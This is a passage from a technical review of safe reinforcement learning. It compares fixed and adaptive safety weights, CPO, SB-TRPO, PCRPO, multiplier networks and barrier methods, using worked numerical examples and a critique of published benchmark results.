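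PID's settings explain much of its mixed record. The researchers tried one combination of gains, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. The basic rule used a dual step size of 0.035. K_I plays the same role as that step size, so, going by the formulas, PID accumulated its response 350 times more slowly than the basic rule.

On Goal, an agent trained on reward alone has a cost of about 48, or 23 over the limit. At K_I = 0.0001, this excess adds 0.0023 to λ per update. If λ is updated once per batch of 20,000 steps, it takes about 1,700 updates, or 35 million steps, to reach 4. In practice it would take longer, because the excess shrinks as λ rises. PID may have failed on Goal because λ hadn't risen far enough. Costs on Circle can reach about 200, so the same gain raises λ much faster there.

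The proportional term had almost no effect, since an excess of 25 adds only 0.0025 to λ through K_P. Stooke and colleagues damped the oscillations on DoggoGoal2 with a K_P of 0.25 or 1, which is thousands of times larger, though their code scales the gradients differently. The October experiment therefore mainly compares slow accumulation with fast accumulation and provides little evidence about whether proportional control works. The revision also used a single PID setting, so its results on PID have the same limitation.

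### Does adaptation remove the sensitivity or move it?

A designer who uses the basic rule must choose the dual step size, η, instead of λ. The rule would help little if results were as sensitive to η as they are to λ.

Choosing a step size for λ should leave more room for error than choosing a fixed weight, because a wrong fixed weight stays wrong throughout training. If the step size is wrong, λ still keeps moving as long as the cost is away from the limit, so the error mostly affects how long the search takes and how far λ overshoots.

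The length of training sets a lower bound on η, and oscillation sets an upper bound. Suppose the right weight is 4, the excess is 20 and training allows 500 updates. Then η must be at least 4/(20 × 500) = 0.0004 for λ to reach 4 before training ends. If the swings become harmful above 0.04, the usable values of η span a factor of 100. With only 50 updates, the lower bound rises to 0.004 and the range shrinks to a factor of 10, so η must be tuned more carefully when training is short.

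Ramirez and colleagues tested this directly outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier to sort examples into two classes, under the requirement that at least 70 per cent of its predictions fall in one of them. Only a narrow range of fixed coefficients gave a satisfactory balance between accuracy and the requirement, while an adaptive multiplier gave satisfactory results over a much broader range of step sizes. This is the clearest evidence that adaptation reduces sensitivity to tuning as well as moving it from the coefficient to the step size. But a classifier has all its training examples from the start, whereas a robot's early policy determines what it experiences next, so a badly timed penalty can do more lasting damage to a robot's learning.

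Evidence from reinforcement learning is less encouraging. In 2022, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* introduced SafeRL-Kit, a toolkit for comparing safe methods, and tested how two methods respond to changes in the multiplier's step size. An ordinary Lagrangian method was tested on a speed-limit task, and Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a neural network to give every state its own multiplier, was tested on a driving task. Raising the step size could make performance dramatically worse, especially for Feasible Actor-Critic. The researchers advise keeping the multiplier's step size far below the policy's, and used 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy.

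Even the recommended step size didn't suit every task. In SafeRL-Kit's main comparison, where the aim was zero cost, the ordinary Lagrangian method was unsafe in 0.03 per cent of steps when balancing a pole on a cart. On the speed-limit task it was unsafe in 27 per cent of steps, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14 percentage points either way over five seeds. The toolkit's own method, which applies a fixed penalty to predicted cost above the limit and then corrects unsafe actions, gave almost identical learning curves for every sufficiently large penalty. Because this penalty doesn't apply to cost within the limit, the result doesn't show that the size of an ordinary fixed weight would matter as little.

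Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, report the same problem on newer code. Their robots face different gravity, friction and mass in every episode. They trained RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with the basic rule) at several step sizes and found large differences in performance. For both methods they chose a step size of 0.035, which Spoor and colleagues also used.

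Their cost limit was zero, which makes the choice of η unusually important. Cost can't be negative, so the basic rule never lowers the weight λ. By the end of training, λ equals its starting value plus η times the total measured cost. Unless the agent becomes perfectly safe, a larger η means a heavier final penalty as well as a faster search. η therefore acts much like a fixed weight, and results are likely to depend on it.

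Even with the best step size, the two methods differed in safety. On the Circle task with the Point robot, RCPO had a return of 30.78 and was unsafe in 2.47 per cent of steps. PPO-Lagrangian had nearly the same return, 30.90, but was unsafe in 13.38 per cent of steps, with a spread of ±6.74 across three seeds. With so few seeds and so much variation, three other runs could have given quite different results.

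Kwon and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the size of the predicted cost, which varies from one environment to another. They instead use a safety score that always lies between −1 and 0, multiplied by a fixed coefficient. They added it to PPO-Lagrangian on Point-Goal and varied the coefficient from 0.05 to 1. The share of unsafe steps stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 per cent, and the return between 17.0 and 19.4. A twentyfold change in a coefficient usually has a larger effect. However, PPO-Lagrangian's ordinary multiplier was still active, so the experiment doesn't show that the bounded score could keep an agent safe on its own.

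Published step sizes are hard to compare. The basic rule in the Leiden experiments uses 0.035, which is 3,500 times SafeRL-Kit's 0.00001. But if SafeRL-Kit updates its multiplier after every step, the multiplier would move by a total of 0.2 per unit of excess over 20,000 steps, while the Leiden rule would update once, by 0.035 per unit. SafeRL-Kit also calculates the excess from a critic's prediction of future cost, whereas the Leiden code uses the measured cost of whole episodes.

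### An adaptive coefficient without a limit

Some adaptive weights are not adjusted to meet a cost limit, and these keep more of the sensitivity of a fixed weight. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) trains a policy from recorded behaviour, without letting it act in the environment and without reward or cost labels. The recordings all earn high returns, but a small set of them shows behaviour to avoid. The program learns to predict cost by contrasting this set with the rest. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with a penalty of α times the policy's own predicted future cost.

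The adaptive version computes the coefficient as

α = ᾱ / average of exp(Q_data − Q_policy)

where Q_data is the predicted future cost of the recorded action, Q_policy is that of the policy's own action, and the designer chooses ᾱ. If the policy's actions are all 1 unit costlier than the recorded ones, α is about 2.7ᾱ. If they are all 1 unit cheaper, α is about 0.37ᾱ.

Burnwal and colleagues compared a fixed α with the adaptive version on a level-2 Circle task, at values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1, with five seeds each. The adaptive version consistently reached a lower cost, but its results still depended on ᾱ.

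This is unsurprising given the formula. When the policy has the same cost as the recordings, α equals ᾱ, so ᾱ is still a hand-set weight on cost. Unlike the basic rule, the formula does not accumulate violations to push the policy towards a chosen limit. Whenever the policy has uniformly higher cost than the recordings, the adaptive version penalises it more heavily than a fixed α equal to ᾱ would. Part of the adaptive version's lower cost may therefore come from a larger average penalty, which a designer could have had by raising the fixed α. Comparing the two versions' returns at equal cost would separate the benefit of adapting from the effect of penalising more.

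### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Comparing fixed and adaptive weights fairly requires the same task, base algorithm, networks, number of training steps, cost limit, and scaling of reward and cost, with enough seeds to show the spread of results. Experimenters must also choose the policy they evaluate in the same way for each method. If they evaluate the final policy for one method and the best policy found during training for another, the second has an advantage unrelated to λ.

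Tuning effort is harder to equalise, and the three methods received very different amounts of it. To find λ* for one task in the October experiments, Spoor and colleagues tried 25 weights, with ten seeds per weight and 10 million steps per run, or 2.5 billion steps in all. The basic adaptive rule needed 100 million steps, because they ran it at a single step size, 0.035. Its strong results look more impressive given so little tuning, although 0.035 was hardly a blind guess, since it also came out best in Kwon and colleagues' trials on related tasks. PID was run at one setting, apparently a poor one for Goal.

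However, a search that repeatedly halves an interval can find a fixed weight in fewer training runs than a full grid. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate such a search on a task where at least half of a neural network's connections had to be set to zero. Starting from one coefficient that left 25 per cent of the connections and another that left 85 per cent, the search reached the target in five further training runs. An adaptive method can reach it in one run, if its step size is suitable. For a safety weight between 0.1 and 10, five halvings on a logarithmic scale would narrow λ to within about 15 per cent. This assumes that safety cost falls steadily as λ rises, and noise between seeds could easily lead to the wrong half of the interval being kept.

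A fairer experiment would give every method the same number of trial runs, perhaps seven. The researchers would try seven weights for one method, seven step sizes for another, and seven combinations of gains for PID. They would choose each method's best setting from these runs and judge it on new seeds, so that a lucky trial run couldn't decide the result. They would also report how the other settings did, since a method that works at six of its seven settings is easier to use than one that works at only one, even if their best results are equal.

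The fair budget also depends on how many cost limits the designer cares about. A λ-profile shows which weight to use for any cost limit within its range, so one sweep can serve a designer who hasn't yet decided on a limit, while the basic rule needs a new run for each limit. If training takes place on real equipment, the comparison should also count unsafe events in every trial run, including runs with weights and step sizes the designer later rejects.

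## Methods that replace the single weight

Methods with a fixed or adaptive weight usually set λ before computing the direction of the policy update, then apply the same λ to cost in every state. Some newer methods solve for a new multiplier within each update. Others alternate between optimizing reward and cost, give each state its own weight, or give safety strict priority over reward. These methods partly deliver the reduction in tuning that their inventors often advertise, but nearly all of them have a setting that moves the policy along the trade-off much as λ did.

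### A constrained problem at every update

A policy with only two parameters is enough to compare several of these methods. Suppose return rises fastest when the parameters move along g = (2, 0), and cost falls fastest when they move along s = (−1, 1). A small move Δ then raises return by g·Δ and lowers cost by s·Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The two directions are 135 degrees apart, so a small step along either one makes the other objective worse.

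CPO, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, treats each update as a small constrained optimization problem. It uses a fresh batch of experience to estimate the gradients of return and cost, and the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. It then looks for the update that raises return most while bringing the estimated cost within the limit. The update must also stay inside a trust region, a bound δ on how far the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old ones.

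The best move points in the direction g + λs, once the program has corrected for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. The program calculates λ. In the example, if no correction is needed and the trust region allows a move of length 1, λ = 1 + e/√(2 − e²), where e is the excess over the limit.

| Excess e | λ | Move | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | 0 | (1, 0) | +2 | +1 |
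| 0 | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | +1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| 1.4 | 8 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| 2 | none | (−0.71, 0.71) | −1.41 | −1.41 |

The last row shows a recovery step. No permitted move can remove an excess of 2, so CPO lowers cost as fast as it can, regardless of return.

Because CPO computes λ from scratch at every update, λ can't lag behind a newly learned skill as an adaptive multiplier does. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with an adaptive multiplier that used the same kind of trust region. CPO's cost quickly settled near the limit, while the adaptive rule often overshot or undershot it. Starting the adaptive multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robots safe but could cut their return substantially.

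CPO picks its penalty coefficients automatically, as Achiam and colleagues write, but the coefficients depend on the designer's choice of δ, which sets the size of the trust region. If the trust region allowed a move of length 2, an excess of 2 would no longer trigger recovery, and λ would be 2.

CPO's safety guarantee also depends on δ. After an update, the discounted cost can exceed the limit by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 1,400ε, which is too loose to be reassuring. When Belouadah and colleagues ran CPO with a limit of 25, its cost ended at 28.1 on the Hopper velocity task and 33.3 on CarButton.

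### Reserving part of each step for safety

Recovery steps become a serious problem when the limit is zero, because an untrained policy almost always exceeds it. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example. An agent decides whether to enter a second state, which holds the reward. One of the two actions there is harmful. The best policy always enters and then acts safely. But as long as the agent has any chance of choosing the harmful action, entering more often raises expected cost, so an exact version of CPO never makes entry more likely. If the agent starts by entering half the time, it can never earn more than half the available return.

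Their method, SB-TRPO, asks for only part of the possible safety improvement at each update. It computes the best move for return and the best move for cost within the trust region, then mixes them. If the return move would raise cost by a and the cost move would lower it by m, the share given to the cost move is

μ = (a + βm)/(a + m)

where the safety bias β is the fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction that the update must achieve. The share is zero if the return move already lowers cost enough.

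In the two-parameter example, a is 1 and m is 1.41. With β = 0.2, the mixed move raises return by 0.19 and lowers cost by 0.28. With β = 0.75, the value Wagner and colleagues used on every task, the move lowers cost by 1.06 but also lowers return by 0.91. Return rises only if β is below about 0.29. Their guarantee that both quantities improve doesn't apply here because it requires the return gradient and the cost move to be at most 90 degrees apart.

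Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO against ten other methods with the limit set to zero, using five random seeds. Each table cell gives the average return and the share of episodes without a violation. The Circle and Goal tasks are at level 2.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 99% | 0.96 / 99% | 13 / 81% |
| Point Goal | 2.4 / 68% | −1.5 / 86% | 0.11 / 79% |
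| Hopper velocity | 860 / 100% | 880 / 100% | 160 / 60% |
| Swimmer velocity | 49 / 98% | −3.8 / 99% | 21 / 33% |

CPO was safe but often earned little reward, as expected from the example. Its updates on Car Circle were mostly 90 degrees or more from the return gradient, which suggests that it spent much of training in recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from that gradient. On Hopper, however, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO.

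In theory, β shouldn't affect the final policy. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with exact updates and finitely many states and actions, any β strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the lowest possible cost and the highest return available at that cost. In their experiments, however, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 produced more safe episodes and less return, with the final policies lying along a nearly straight frontier. In practice, training evidently stops before it reaches the optimum the theorem describes. Wagner and colleagues attribute the violations that remain under every method they tested to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients.

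The SB-TRPO paper concludes from its β sweep that the method isn't overly sensitive to β. The sweep supports this in the sense that SB-TRPO still finds good trade-offs, at least within the narrow range tested. But a designer who wants a particular level of safety has to tune β much like a fixed λ, because the same β of 0.75 left 1 per cent of episodes unsafe on Car Circle and 32 per cent on Point Goal. The right β also depends on the implementation. With a learned critic in place of the paper's simpler way of estimating advantages, β had to be raised to 0.8 for a comparable balance.

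Wagner and colleagues similarly object to positive cost limits because they need tuning for each task. When they raised the other methods' limit from 0 to 15, policies on Car Circle and the velocity tasks became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. This is a good argument against choosing a limit carelessly, though a limit is still easier for an outsider to interpret than β.

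### Switching between reward and cost

CRPO (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) needs no multiplier. According to *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024), it updates the policy only to increase reward while cost is within the limit, and only to reduce cost when cost exceeds it.

Alternating between the two updates still produces a weight. Suppose that, near the limit, a reward update raises cost by 2 and a cost update lowers it by 6. To stay there, the program has to make three reward updates for every cost update. Over four updates the policy moves in the direction 3g + s, as it would with λ = 1/3. If the designer doubles the size of the reward updates, the program makes half as many of them per cost update, and the average direction stays the same. CRPO therefore finds the balance from the limit, without a dual step size. The size of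 the updates still determines how far cost swings around the limit, and a robot with only the policies A and C from earlier sections would keep switching between them.

Gu and colleagues' own method, PCRPO, softens the switching with a band around the limit. Above the band it lowers cost only, and below the band it raises return only. Inside the band it pursues both goals, and if their gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other. For the return direction, this projection is

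g⁺ = g − (g·s / |s|²)s

In the two-parameter example, g·s is −2 and |s|² is 2, so g⁺ = (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1). Moving along (1, 1) raises return and leaves cost unchanged. Projecting s the same way gives s⁺ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1), which lowers cost and leaves return unchanged. PCRPO averages the two and moves along (0.5, 1), so return rises by 1 and cost falls by 0.5. Averaging g and s without projection gives (0.5, 0.5), which raises return by the same amount but doesn't lower cost.

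The average gives each projected direction a weight of 0.5. With weights of b for g⁺ and c for s⁺, return rises by 2b and cost falls by c, so the ratio of b to c sets the trade-off within an update. Even after projection, the combined direction depends on the units of reward, and doubling every reward changes it to (1, 1.5). If the trust region keeps the length of the move constant, each update then lowers cost by 38 per cent less than before.

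Projection doesn't determine where on the Pareto frontier training stops. On a smooth frontier, g and s point in exactly opposite directions, so both projections are zero and training halts wherever it is in the band. The edges of the band therefore matter a great deal, as Gu and colleagues found in an ablation on a walking task. With a fixed band reaching 20 above and below the limit, cost converged to the edge of the band. When they shrank the band to zero width during training, cost converged to the limit.

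PCRPO has no multiplier, so Gu and colleagues present it as free of the tuning that multipliers need, but its users still have to choose the two edges of the band and how fast they shrink. On the walking task, Gu and colleagues made no safety updates during the first 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration. Their proof of steady improvement also contains a weight, because the function they prove to increase has the gradient g + s, which makes it return minus cost with λ = 1.

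PCRPO achieved a higher return and a lower cost than CRPO on both tasks where the two were compared directly. It also balanced reward and safety better than CRPO did with every band tested on the walking task, so it seems to help even when the band isn't ideal.

### A weight for every state

A single λ applies the same weight in every state, so it can make a robot too cautious on open floor and not cautious enough beside a hazard. Multiplier networks, such as the one in Feasible Actor-Critic, instead output a separate weight λ(x) for each state x.

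Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why multiplier networks are unstable. Suppose the state is a single number x and the network is λ(x) = wx. With a dual step size of 0.1, a violation of 1 at x = 2 should raise λ(2) by 0.1 and leave λ unchanged at other states. Gradient ascent instead increases w by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, which raises λ(2) by 0.4 and λ(1) by 0.2, even though no violation occurred at x = 1.

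Larger networks have the same problem, though it is less obvious. A penalty learned at a hazard can spread to nearby safe states. Once the policy stops visiting a dangerous region, further training can also erase the penalty there, even though the region is still dangerous.

The new method, ALaM, computes a target for each state,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) is the predicted discounted cost from x onwards and ρ is a penalty factor. It then trains the network to match these targets, as one would train any network to fit data. Like other augmented Lagrangian methods, ALaM also adds a quadratic penalty, here on F(x), so the policy reacts to danger before the network has caught up. Whenever the typical violation exceeds 1/ρ, the program multiplies ρ by a constant greater than 1, up to a cap.

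Zhang and colleagues report that ALaM, combined with soft actor-critic, trained more steadily than existing safe methods and beat them on both safety and return. They also prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that return is concave and cost convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent everything exactly. These conditions rarely hold in practice.

Another weakness of their implementation is that the target for a state's weight is never lower than its present value, because no step has a negative cost and so F(x) can't be negative. If the critic wrongly predicts a cost of 0.01 in a perfectly safe state, then with ρ = 10 the weight there rises by 10 over 100 multiplier updates, and only inaccurate fitting can lower it again. How cautious the policy becomes therefore partly depends on the designer's choices of ρ, its growth rate, its cap and the number of updates.

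Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, avoid the extra network. Their method, Objective Suppression, mutes the reward wherever a safety critic predicts danger. If Q_R and Q_C are the predicted future reward and cost of an action, and there is only one kind of harm, the update uses

e^(−κQ_C)Q_R − wQ_C²

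The designer chooses both w and κ. The formula can be rewritten as Q_R − λQ_C, with λ = wQ_C e^(κQ_C), so the weight on cost rises steeply with the predicted cost Q_C. With w = 1 and κ = 2, λ is 0.12 at a predicted cost of 0.1 and 7.4 at a predicted cost of 1. With κ = 4, λ is 0.15 and 55 at the same predicted costs. Changing κ therefore has little effect in safe situations but can have a large effect in dangerous ones.

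Zhou and colleagues combined their method, Objective Suppression, with Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate policy when the critic predicts danger. Collisions fell by 33 per cent on a task where a four-legged robot has to avoid moving obstacles, and violations fell by at least half in a driving simulator, without a large loss of return in either test. They found that the combination worked better than Objective Suppression alone.

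Zhou and colleagues developed this formula from a simpler one that switches abruptly between reward and safety. They criticise the simpler version partly because it needs a weight w for each kind of harm, and a poor choice lets one kind outweigh the rest. Their final formula still contains those weights, and adds κ. It also has no cost limit, so it does not adjust w or κ to reduce violations if they persist.

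### Safety first, or a penalty near the limit

A strict ordering removes the exchange rate between reward and cost. The program first finds the policies with the lowest cost, then uses return only to choose among them. LexiSafe (2026) takes this approach, learning safety before reward. A strict ordering amounts to an infinitely large λ. For the three-policy robot, it always selects A, the policy with no cost, even if C's return were 20,000 instead of 20.

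To get policy B, which has a cost of 25, the designer has to let the second stage exceed the lowest cost by 25, which amounts to setting a cost limit. Some tolerance is usually necessary because a learning program can't be certain that it has reached the lowest cost. In theory, SB-TRPO guarantees the same strict ordering, but its policies on the two Goal tasks finished with an average cost of 18.

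Other methods keep one objective but change its shape near the limit. Cost-modulated rewards and the incrementally rising penalties of IP3O, both from 2025, belong to this group. An older method, IPO (2020), shows how the steepness of such a change acts as a weight. IPO adds a logarithmic barrier to the return, which can be written as

m log(d − J_C)

where m is the strength of the barrier. The term drops towards minus infinity as cost approaches the limit. Near any given policy it has the same effect as a weight of m/(d − J_C). If the robot may mix policies A and C, each extra unit of cost is worth 0.2 units of return, so training settles 5m below the limit. For a limit of 25, that means a cost of 20 with m = 1 and 24 with m = 0.2.

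Belouadah and colleagues ran IPO with one penalty setting on nine tasks, and its average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on eight of them, even though its logarithmic barrier is meant to keep the cost below the limit. They note that IPO has to start from a safe policy. The logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, so the barrier gives no useful guidance to a policy that starts there or that noise pushes over the limit.

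Their own method, CSPO (2026), keeps an ordinary Lagrange multiplier and adds a correction when cost exceeds the limit. The correction depends on how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters. If the excess is e and the cost gradient has length n, the shortest way back to the limit is a move of length e/n. CSPO accordingly raises the weight on cost from λ to

λ + αe/n²

In the two-parameter example, n² is 2, so with α = 0.3 an excess of 1 adds 0.15 to the weight. If the cost gradient were twice as long, the addition would be only about 0.04, because a smaller increase would be enough.

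Belouadah and colleagues define α as the fraction of the violation that an update should remove. An update would remove that fraction if the program took the full corrective step and nothing else affected the policy. In training, a small learning rate scales down the correction, which also competes with the reward gradient, so α serves as a general strength setting. Measuring cost in different units leaves the correction unchanged, but multiplying every reward by 10 makes the correction a tenth as strong relative to the reward.

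CSPO had the highest return among the methods that met the limit on all four navigation tasks. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, its return was 2,008, well below PID's 2,798 within the same limit. CSPO also got back within the limit faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task. On PointGoal, a violation lasted an average of 3.1 rounds of training under CSPO and 7.1 under PPO-Lagrangian.

APPO is a more demanding comparison because it also adds a quadratic penalty, though it ignores the steepness of the cost. CSPO recovered faster than APPO on the navigation tasks but more slowly on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Belouadah and colleagues attribute the slower recoveries to CSPO's design, which is cautious where the cost is steep. On Ant, CSPO took 3.6 rounds to recover in flat regions and 5.3 in steep ones.

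They attribute CSPO's advantage over APPO to the adjustment for steepness. But they set α to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the velocity tasks, while APPO used a penalty factor of 0.2 throughout. Some of the advantage may therefore come from choosing a better strength for each group of tasks. The comparison would have been fairer if APPO had also had a separate setting for each group.

CSPO depends less than PPO-Lagrangian on the multiplier's settings. Starting values of the multiplier from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar final returns and costs, although 0.1 made the policy too cautious. Changing the dual step size mostly affected the course of training and had little effect on the result.

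Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the best α varies between tasks. They tried setting it automatically, as the excess divided by the cost limit, with a maximum of 1. This controlled cost about as well as a fixed α, but it didn't consistently match or improve on the return from a well-tuned one.

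## Favouring reward in easy environments and safety in hard ones

Whatever method designers use, they usually have to adjust some setting to suit the environment. One intuitive approach is to favour reward when there are few hazards and safety when there are many. For example, a delivery robot would train with a small safety weight for an empty hall and a large one for a crowded workshop.

It is hard to find a paper that states this as a rule. The nearest published example is a table of settings in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), which introduces COX-Q. The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0.001 on navigation tasks, where the robot meets hazards only occasionally, and at 1 on velocity tasks and on driving in traffic. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The velocity tasks aren't obviously harder, since the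 robots move alone, but a robot that runs too fast incurs a cost at every step. Driving may need the higher starting value because its cost limit is 0.01, compared with 10 for navigation.

The starting values mainly affect early training. At the learning rate used for navigation, 0.0005, a steady excess of 1 would raise the multiplier from 0.001 to 1 in about 2,000 updates. The episode length and several other settings also differ between the groups of tasks, so the results don't show whether the different starting values helped.

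### The case for the rule

A program might update the policy after every 20 episodes. If the robot has one violation every ten episodes, a batch contains two on average, and chance typically moves that number by about 1.4, or 70 per cent. If the robot has ten independent violations per episode, a batch contains about 200, and the typical error is 7 per cent. The weight λ multiplies this error along with the cost. A heavy weight therefore pushes the policy in random directions and prevents little harm when violations are rare. When violations are frequent, an agent that first learns to maximise reward does a lot of damage before a slowly growing penalty corrects it.

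There is some evidence that the weight matters less where hazards are sparse. On the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues counted how often COX-Q's exploration had to resolve a conflict between raising reward and lowering cost. This happened less than 10 per cent of the time during the first 200,000 steps, and less than 2 per cent of the time on PointPush1.

Caution also slows learning. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) varied the threshold for acceptable risk in five environments. Stricter thresholds led to fewer failures, but reward rose more slowly. This supports part of the argument for favouring reward in easy environments, though it doesn't show that caution slows learning more where hazards are rare.

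Even with a fixed weight, however, the total penalty increases with the number of steps a robot spends in hazards. At λ = 0.1, a robot that spends 10 steps in hazards loses 1 unit of return, and one that spends 100 steps there loses 10. If the designer also raises λ to 0.5 for the second robot, its loss rises to 50. Whether the extra penalty is justified depends on how much return the robot must give up to avoid each hazard.

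### Three meanings of "hard"

An environment can be hard because the task is difficult to learn, hazards are dense or the cost limit is restrictive. The table shows how the weight must change if the environment becomes harder in each of these ways. It uses the earlier example of the robot that crosses three hazards per episode at a cost of 10 each, where the detours lose 1, 2 and 6 units of return.

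| Change | Cost limit | Weight that just meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Steering takes longer to learn | 20 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Two hazards of each kind | 20 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Two hazards of each kind | 40 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Tighter limit | 10 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Slow learning doesn't change the weight, because the Pareto frontier consists of the best policies that exist, however long an agent takes to find them. If the robot could never learn to steer accurately, though, it would need wider detours, and the frontier would change. Spoor and colleagues also found that the best weight dropped for Push, the task they ranked hardest, which suggests that difficulty is a poor guide to choosing the weight.

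Denser hazards require a larger weight if the cost limit stays at 20, but not if the limit doubles along with the hazards. With a limit of zero, the robot has to avoid every hazard, so λ must exceed 0.6 whether there are three hazards or six. The required weight also depends on the layout. If one detour avoids two hazards, removing 20 units of cost and losing 2 units of return, the robot loses only 0.1 units of return per unit of cost removed. Crowded hazards can also block short detours, which increases this loss.

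If the frontier between reward and cost gets steeper as cost falls, a tighter cost limit never calls for a smaller weight on safety. A tight limit is the most reliable reason to favour safety, but it can also apply in an easy environment, such as an almost empty room.

Benchmark levels can change more than one kind of difficulty at once. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) has eight simulated tasks with three levels each. In Point Goal, the higher levels have smaller goals and more hazards of more kinds, while the cost limit stays at 25. If a heavier weight works better on level 3, the designer can't tell which change was responsible. In Spider Lift, each level instead requires the robot to keep one more leg off the ground, which changes what counts as unsafe.

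### Easy tasks that pay well

The penalty for unsafe behaviour must exceed the reward the agent can gain from it. An easy task may offer a lot of this reward, which fits Tessler and colleagues' suggestion that agents need larger penalties where they earn more.

Results in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) allow a rough check. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on reward alone in four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They also recorded a person steering the robots by keyboard, who incurred no cost on any task. A λ above the break-even weight in the table favours the person's driving over SAC's. The table lists the tasks from easiest to hardest, following the paper's description, with the last two grouped as the hardest.

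| Task | SAC: return / cost | Person: return | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle2 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 24.28 | 0.09 |
| PointGoal1 | 27.47 / 49.15 | 11.39 | 0.33 |
| CarButton1 | 19.49 / 299.27 | 14.11 | 0.02 |
| CarPush2 | 1.50 / 245.36 | 7.46 | 0 |

The two hardest tasks have the lowest break-even weights. On CarPush2, the person drove more safely and got more reward, so any positive weight favours the person's policy. PointGoal1 has the largest break-even weight because the reward-only agent gains a lot of return from relatively few unsafe steps.

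These numbers come from only two policies per task, and neither is necessarily the best of its kind. The scale of the rewards also differs between tasks. Still, a designer who gave the two easier tasks a weight of 0.05 and the two harder ones 0.5 would favour reckless driving on the easier tasks and use at least 25 times the break-even weight on the harder ones.

### Caution that teaches the agent to do nothing

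A heavy weight can also make an agent stand still, as probably happened on Ant-Circle. On CarPush2, a robot that never moves gets about zero reward and, if the hazards don't move either, incurs no cost. It then scores higher than the SAC policy at any λ above 1.50/245.36, or about 0.006. The person's policy scores higher still, but an agent that has stopped moving won't discover it.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, reproduced this in Island Navigation, a small grid world where stepping into water brings a penalty and ends the episode. They varied the map between episodes so that the agent couldn't memorise a route. After early penalties, the agent came to expect low reward almost everywhere. It moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit and rarely reached the goal. When they kept the penalty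 the same but added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's input, the agent learned to tell risky cells from safe ones and solved the task.

Inaction doesn't always make an agent safer. Li and colleagues compared two exploration methods on a simulated overtaking task with a cost limit of 0.01. In 2,000 test runs, COX-Q had 99 collisions and always finished in time. The other method ran out of time in 887 runs and still had 97 collisions, so its greater hesitancy brought almost no gain in safety. However, the researchers trained each method only once.

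A task can also be so difficult that the safety weight hardly matters. On the Humanoid velocity task, none of the methods Li and colleagues used for comparison could make the robot walk fast enough to break the speed limit. The right safety weight is zero until the robot can run, even though the humanoid has more joints to control than the other three robots tested.

### Evidence across difficulty levels

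*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence for giving safety more weight in dangerous environments. It introduces a benchmark with eight kinds of robot, from simple arms to a humanoid, and compares seven safe methods with TRPO, an algorithm that ignores cost. The cost limit was zero throughout. In one test, the Point robot had to reach goals among eight static hazards or eight "ghosts", which slowly chase it.

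TRPO's cost rose considerably when ghosts replaced the static hazards. Most of the safe methods became safer relative to TRPO and kept about the same relative reward, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the methods are resilient to harder constraints. But they divide each method's cost by TRPO's, so a method's relative cost can fall even when its own cost rises. If TRPO's cost went from 10 to 40 and a safe method's from 5 to 12, the relative cost would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 while the robot spent more than twice as many steps in danger.

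TRPO-Lagrangian's safety advantage over IPO, the logarithmic barrier method, was larger among ghosts. The basic rule raises λ faster where measured costs are higher, so TRPO-Lagrangian in effect applies the easy/hard rule automatically, whereas IPO's barrier has a fixed strength. The comparison seems to favour a weight that grows with danger, but a logarithmic barrier works badly at a limit of zero because any positive cost already exceeds it.

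Zhao and colleagues found no overall trend in reward or cost as robots had more joints and became harder to control. Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms, but with legged robots they earned a mediocre reward and were the safest. CPO-based methods kept their reward high on complex robots but became less safe.

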